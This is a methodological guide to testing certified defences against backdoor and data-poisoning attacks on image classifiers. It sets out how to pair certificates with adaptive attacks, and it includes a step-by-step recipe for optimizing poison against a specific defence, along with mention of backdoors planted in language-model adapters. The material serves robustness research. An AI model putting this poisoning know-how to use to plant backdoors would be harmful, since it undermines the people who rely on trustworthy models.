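Certified and measured accuracy bracket the worst case only if a team plans the proof and the attack together for the same system. The eight steps below do this for an image classifier. They assume that the defender computes the certificates from clean data, with exceptions for RAB noted where they apply.

Published experiments often leave out some of these steps. Abad and colleagues' review of defences with and without certificates shows how often.

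| Fault | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Reliance on MNIST or CIFAR-10 | 73% of defences |
| No adaptive attacker | about 42% of defences |
| No running time | about 95% of papers |
| No accuracy on clean images | about 52% of papers at AI conferences, 61% at security conferences |
| No public code | about 20% of papers |

Abad and colleagues say in one place that 73% of defences were tested on these two datasets, and in another that 73% were tested only on these two. The first is more plausible because most defences in the review used three datasets.

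### 1. Write the threat model down once

The certification program and the attack program should read the threat model and the budget from the same file. A third program should measure how far each attack departs from the clean data, in the certificate's units, and reject any attack that exceeds the budget. This catches counting errors, such as treating an overwritten image as one change when it counts as two in the proof.

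The file should also state what the attacker knows. Chen and colleagues point out that a certificate for bagging is meaningful only if the team can reproduce both the sampling and the training. Wang and colleagues therefore sort the training examples and fix the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. A certificate for a fixed seed covers even an attacker who knows the seed. An attacker who doesn't know it may do less damage, so testing with one can underestimate the worst case.

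### 2. Certify and attack the same system on the same inputs

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack must come from the same training procedure, settings and list of test images. The team should draw this list at random before running any attack, and remove only images that already belong to the attacker's target class. It should keep images on which a simple trigger fails, because an optimized attack may succeed on them. Removing them would also leave mainly images with narrow vote margins, as in RAB's evaluation.

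The team should also measure each attack's success rate on an undefended model. If an attack fails there too, its failure against the defence is little evidence that the defence works. Many papers omit the undefended success rate, according to Abad and colleagues. In their experiments, two of the five attacks hardly worked on MNIST, so it was no surprise that detectors missed them there.

#### A control model that nobody poisoned

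A defended model can misclassify a triggered image because of the poison, the trigger alone, or a loss of accuracy caused by the defence. To separate these causes, the team retrains the defended system on unpoisoned data and tests both versions on images with and without the trigger.

In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) show how misleading results can be without such a control. They studied defences without certificates, most of which repair a model after training, and examined how much each repair lowers accuracy on clean images. BackdoorBench, a public benchmark, measures this loss only on poisoned models. For three of its sixteen attacks, an unsuitable setting stops the training steps from getting smaller, so the poisoned models have unusually low accuracy before the defence is applied. Further training on clean data then raises their accuracy, so the defence appears to improve accuracy instead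 of reducing it.

Xu and colleagues applied the same defences to twin models, which had the same settings and seed but no working backdoor. The twins' training data contained up to ten poisoned images because BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning rate of zero. With the unsuitable setting, three defences raised the accuracy of the twins for the WaNet attack by 1.84 points on average. After Xu and colleagues corrected the setting, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points. The apparent gain therefore came from the training schedule, not from removing a backdoor. Two of the 48 defence papers they read in full used such results to claim that a defence does not reduce accuracy.

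Even with a sound schedule, a defence can damage a model that has no backdoor to remove. In the BadNets experiments, the twin lost between 0.13 and 5.70 points under seven of the eight defences, and the eighth ruined it. Under SAU, one of the seven, the twin lost 2.70 points but the poisoned model lost only 1.39.

For a certificate that starts from clean data, the control needs no extra training, because the team has already trained the clean system to compute the certificates. RAB needs two more sets of models, one trained on entirely clean data and the other on data with the attacker's labels but without the attacker's patterns. The second set provides the comparison used in RAB's certificate.

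### 3. Look for false certificates first

If an attack within the budget changes a certified prediction, the program has a bug, the proof is flawed, or the certificate is one of the few that are false because of sampling error. A bug or a flawed proof would invalidate every later comparison, so this check comes before any measurement of the gap. The flawed privacy accounting found in 2026 shows that published proofs can be wrong.

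Some checks don't require training on poisoned data. For partition aggregation, the team can take the recorded votes, switch as many as the certified radius allows and confirm that the prediction never changes. In the earlier example of a 70 to 30 vote, switching 20 votes produces a 50 to 50 tie, so a program that reports a radius of 20 instead of 19 has mishandled the tie.

On small problems, the team can compare the program's output with an exact answer. Sosnin and colleagues' solver finds the worst case for a few flipped labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) computes exact certificates against flipped labels for sufficiently wide neural networks in polynomial time. If an exact method can overturn a prediction that the program certified, the program or its proof is wrong.

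PECAN's trigger check uses proof methods for evasion attacks, and *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests such methods. It provides 26 models with 206 hidden counterexamples, which are inputs within the budget that a model misclassifies but that ordinary attacks seldom find. The benchmark became part of an annual competition for these methods. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) explains that every problem in the benchmark had a counterexample that year, so a method that declared a model safe probably had a bug. The benchmark appears again in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). A team could test a backdoor certificate in the same way. One person would find a damaging training set by exhaustive search on a small problem and hide it from the people who write the certification program.

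Rounding can also produce false certificates, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic but computers store numbers with limited precision. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) presents attacks that exploit rounding to break certified guarantees against evasion. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) warns that a dishonest company could use such errors to fake certificates on a known test set. It also offers a corrected procedure that adds almost no computing time for images.

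With randomized smoothing, a certified prediction can change under attack even if the certificate is correct, because the certificate covers the vote of an unlimited number of models and the attacked system has only a finite number. For example, with two classes and 1,000 models, a certified class that drops to 490 votes under attack could still have the true majority. The probability that a class with a true majority gets 473 votes or fewer is below 5%.

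A team that certifies the poisoned system can also compare each certified answer on a triggered image with the clean system's answer on the same image without the trigger. If the certificate covers both poison and trigger, the two answers must match, even where the clean system's answer is wrong.

### 4. Optimize the attack against the defended system

Testing starts with ordinary triggers because they take few resources to run and some defences fail even against them. In Abad and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, BadNets still had an attack success rate of 93.8% against one defence, Compatibility Clustering. Testing three triggers of different kinds is more informative than testing ten similar patches.

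The team then designs an attack for this particular defence:

1. Train the defended system on clean data and record how each model votes on a separate set of triggered images.
2. Pick the predictions with the narrowest leads as targets.
3. Place the poisoned images where they reach the models that matter most for those votes. For randomized smoothing, where every model receives all the poison, choose instead which training images to alter.
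4. Search for the most damaging trigger, image content and labels, using a few of the models.
5. Retrain the full system on the best candidates and keep the one that leaves the lowest accuracy.

The search should start from the ordinary triggers, so that its result is at least as damaging as they are. Retraining is essential because the poison acts only through training, and because an attack that works on a substitute may fail on the real system, as Mehra and colleagues' first poison did.

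The attacker should tune the attack on images outside the test list. Otherwise the attack may overfit the test images, and the measured accuracy will be lower than the accuracy on new images under the same attack.

### 5. Match each certificate with the right measurement

Per-input certificates let the attacker use the whole budget on each input, as *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) points out. Collective certificates do not, so the two need different measurements.

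| Certificate | Measurement to compare it with |
|---|---|
| Per input | Share of inputs that stay correct under every attack tried |
| Collective | Lowest accuracy under any single attack |

Comparing per-input certificates with a single attack is valid, but it widens the gap between certified and measured robustness, because each certificate allows for an attack tailored to its own input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) describes certified accuracy as loose for this reason when one attack targets the whole test set.

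Comparing a collective certificate with the number of inputs that survive every attack can make a valid certificate look violated. In the earlier example with five models and three images, no image survives both the attack on model 3 and the attack on model 4. The certificate holds because each attack on its own leaves one prediction correct.

Wang and colleagues calculated both certificates for partition aggregation with a budget of one insertion or deletion. On CIFAR-10 with 50 models, the per-input figure was 67.85% and the collective one was 68.79%. On MNIST, the two were equal. Larger budgets may produce larger differences. Wang and colleagues call the per-input figure "certified fraction" and use "certified accuracy" only for the collective one, so readers have to check which one a paper reports. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives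 another collective certificate for partition aggregation.

### 6. Raise the budget until the attack succeeds

An attack that fails at one budget does not show how close it came to succeeding. If the team keeps raising the budget until the attack succeeds on an input, the true radius for that input is at least the certified radius and less than the budget that succeeded. For example, if 100 models vote 57 to 43 and ties go to the second class, the certified radius is six insertions. If the best attack first succeeds with 35 insertions, the true radius is between 6 and 34.

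The team has to repeat the search at each budget, because an attack tuned for 10 images may waste most of a budget of 30 images. An attacker with a larger budget can still use a smaller attack, so the worst-case damage cannot fall as the budget grows. If the measured damage does fall while the seed is held fixed, the search missed a better attack at the larger budget.

Large steps between poisoning budgets can hide how attack success rises. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes backdoors planted in small add-on modules for a language model. Attack success was 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples and 100% with 25. With one seed per budget, the researchers could not tell a sharp threshold from a gradual rise with large random variation, so they ran a finer sweep with several seeds. If success never drops as the number of poisoned examples grows, a team can find a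 threshold between 10 and 25 by testing four more budgets, halving the remaining range each time.

### 7. Report three outcomes and several seeds

For each attack, the team should report the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. It should also report accuracy when the system has to answer every time, which is the figure to compare with certified accuracy.

One training run may not be representative. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) reports success rates for four attacks on CIFAR-10 over five seeds. The rates for three attacks varied by less than half a percentage point, but WaNet's ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) warns that an attack can look successful only because training stopped at a favourable moment. When Abad and colleagues ran BadNets ten times against each defence on CIFAR-100,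 attack success also fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences, although accuracy on clean images was stable for most.

A new seed creates a different defended system with different certificates, so the team should certify and attack the system under each seed. They should report the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack as a pair for each seed, followed by the average and spread of each. Xu and colleagues used 11 seeds for their main comparison and counted each complete rerun of the poisoning, training and defence as one observation.

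### 8. Keep attacks beyond the budget in a separate table

Attacks beyond the budget are worth testing because real attackers don't have to stay within it. Their results cannot refute the certificate or narrow the range for the worst case, so they should go in a separate table that lists the size of each attack next to its result. The table should also include a note if the certificate covers only part of an attack, such as the poisoned images but not the trigger.

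### Intervals, failed attacks and false certificates

If a share p of n test inputs is correct or certified, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 1,000 inputs, this gives a certified accuracy of 55% ± 3.1 points and a measured accuracy of 80% ± 2.5 points. Exact binomial intervals are more reliable for proportions near 0% or 100%.

The gap has a narrower interval than these two suggest. With a sound certificate from clean data, every certified input stays correct under attack, so the gap is the share of inputs that are correct under attack but not certified. If 250 of 1,000 inputs are in this group, the gap is 25 ± 2.7 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give ± 4.0 points. All these intervals reflect only the choice of test inputs, not variation across seeds or the possibility of a stronger attack.

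If an attack fails in all n independent trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives the general form of this limit as −ln(α)/n, where α is the permitted chance of error. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. For example, if 30 randomly drawn poisonings all fail to change a prediction, the 95% limit is 10% by the 3/n approximation and 9.5% by an exact calculation. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a classic warning from medical statistics that an event can still be possible when none has been observed.

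The number of independent trials depends on what is being measured. If one poisoned system classifies a thousand images, that gives a thousand trials of how that system handles new images, but only one trial of the poisoning. The rule also applies only to further attempts of the same kind, so thirty failed attacks with random placement put no limit on how often attacks with aimed placement would succeed.

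For certificates that rely on sampling, the expected number of false ones is at most

number of test inputs × error rate

With an error rate of 0.1%, RAB should issue at most one false certificate per 1,000 images on average. If the errors were independent, fewer than one in 250 runs of 1,000 images would have five or more. But RAB uses the same models to vote on every image, so errors can cluster, and most runs may have none while a few have many. Without assuming independence, the team can conclude only that at most one run in 20 would have 20 or more.

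The team can keep the chance of any false certificate among 1,000 images below 5% by lowering the error rate for each image to 0.005%. With 1,000 models, this reduces the largest provable vote share only from 99.3% to 99.0%. Wang and colleagues warn that these errors accumulate while a system is in use, since a million images at an error rate of 0.1% could produce a thousand false certificates. Partition aggregation has no sampling error, so a single confirmed violation means the program or the proof is wrong.

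### A worked example

All figures in this example are invented. A team tests partition aggregation with 100 models and a certified trigger check on 1,000 images of digits other than zero. The attacker wants the system to answer "0" and may insert ten training images, with any content and labels, and change up to four pixels of each test image. The middle column shows how many images the system classifies correctly when it has to answer. In the last three columns, it may abstain when it cannot certify an answer at this attack budget.

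| Training data | Test images | Correct, forced to answer | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 900 | 550 | 20 | 430 |
| Clean | Optimized trigger | 880 | 535 | 19 | 446 |
| Poisoned | One pixel | 860 | 520 | 18 | 462 |
| Poisoned | Four-pixel patch | 850 | 510 | 18 | 472 |
| Poisoned | Four scattered pixels | 870 | 525 | 19 | 456 |
| Poisoned | Optimized trigger | 740 | 430 | 15 | 555 |

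The first row gives a certified accuracy of 55%. All 550 certified images stay correct under all four attacks, so the team finds no sign of an error. By the 3/n rule, the optimized attack would break fewer than about 0.55% of the certified predictions on new images.

Under the optimized attack, the system makes 160 more errors than the clean system makes on clean images. In the control, the trigger alone accounts for 20 of these errors. The other 140 appear only after poisoned training.

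With only the ordinary triggers, the team would have reported a measured accuracy of 85% and a gap of 30 points. But 820 images survive all three ordinary attacks, and only 700 of those also survive the optimized one. Counting only the images that survive all four attacks reduces the gap to 15 points, or 150 images. At least half of the original gap therefore came from using weak attacks and from comparing a single attack with per-input certificates.

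If the attacker can choose a new training set for each image, worst-case accuracy on these 1,000 images lies between 55% and 70%. To bound worst-case accuracy on new images from the same source, the team takes the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval for 550 correct out of 1,000 and the upper end of the interval for 700 correct. Each end has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the team can say with at least 95% confidence that this accuracy lies between 51.9% and 72.8%.

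For an attacker who must use one training set for all the images, the team computes a collective certificate of 59%. The most damaging single attack leaves 74%, so the worst case on this test list is between the two. The usual confidence interval formula does not apply to the 59%, because the collective calculation treats the images as a group.

The team then repeats the optimized attack under four more seeds. Accuracy over the five runs is 74.0%, 75.2%, 73.1%, 74.6% and 73.8%. The mean is 74.1%, with a 95% interval of about one point either way, so the attack's success does not depend on a lucky seed. In a separate table, the team reports that a faint pattern over the whole image leaves an accuracy of 52%. This is below the certified 55% but doesn't contradict the certificate, because the pattern changes far more than four pixels.

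To narrow the range between 55% and 70%, the team can concentrate on the 150 images that survived every attack without a certificate.

### What it costs and what a small team can skip

Retraining takes most of the computing time. Abad and colleagues' 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days, or about an hour and a half each. If each model in a 1,000-model vote took that long, testing one attack would take about two months on the same hardware.

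Attacking partition aggregation takes much less compute than this suggests. Ten insertions require retraining at most ten of the 100 models, each on about a hundredth of the data. In Finite Aggregation, one image can affect 32 models, so each trial takes more compute.

RAB has no such shortcut, since every noisy copy of the training set contains all the poisoned images. A team can search for an attack with 50 models and use all 1,000 only for the final candidates. But with 50 models, a vote share near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 models, so small differences between candidate attacks may be due to chance.

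If training an exact twin takes too much compute, a clean model with the same training settings but a different seed can sometimes replace it. Xu and colleagues found that this substitution gave an average error of 0.12 to 0.68 points for four defences with stable results. For four others, the error was 1.58 to 6.79 points, too large for comparing small differences. Their main table, with seven attacks and eight defences, took only 118 GPU-hours because each defence used a single model rather than a vote among many.

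A small team can leave out the collective certificate, which is hard to compute for large test sets. The per-input figure is still a valid but looser lower bound for a single attack. The team can also use only one dataset, as long as it doesn't generalise from the result, and repeat only the clean run and the most damaging attack under several seeds. If it can run only one extensive search, an attack designed for the defence will be more informative than a large number of additional ordinary triggers. Even the smallest team can include the written budget, the check on recorded votes and the separate count of abstentions, because they require almost no computing.
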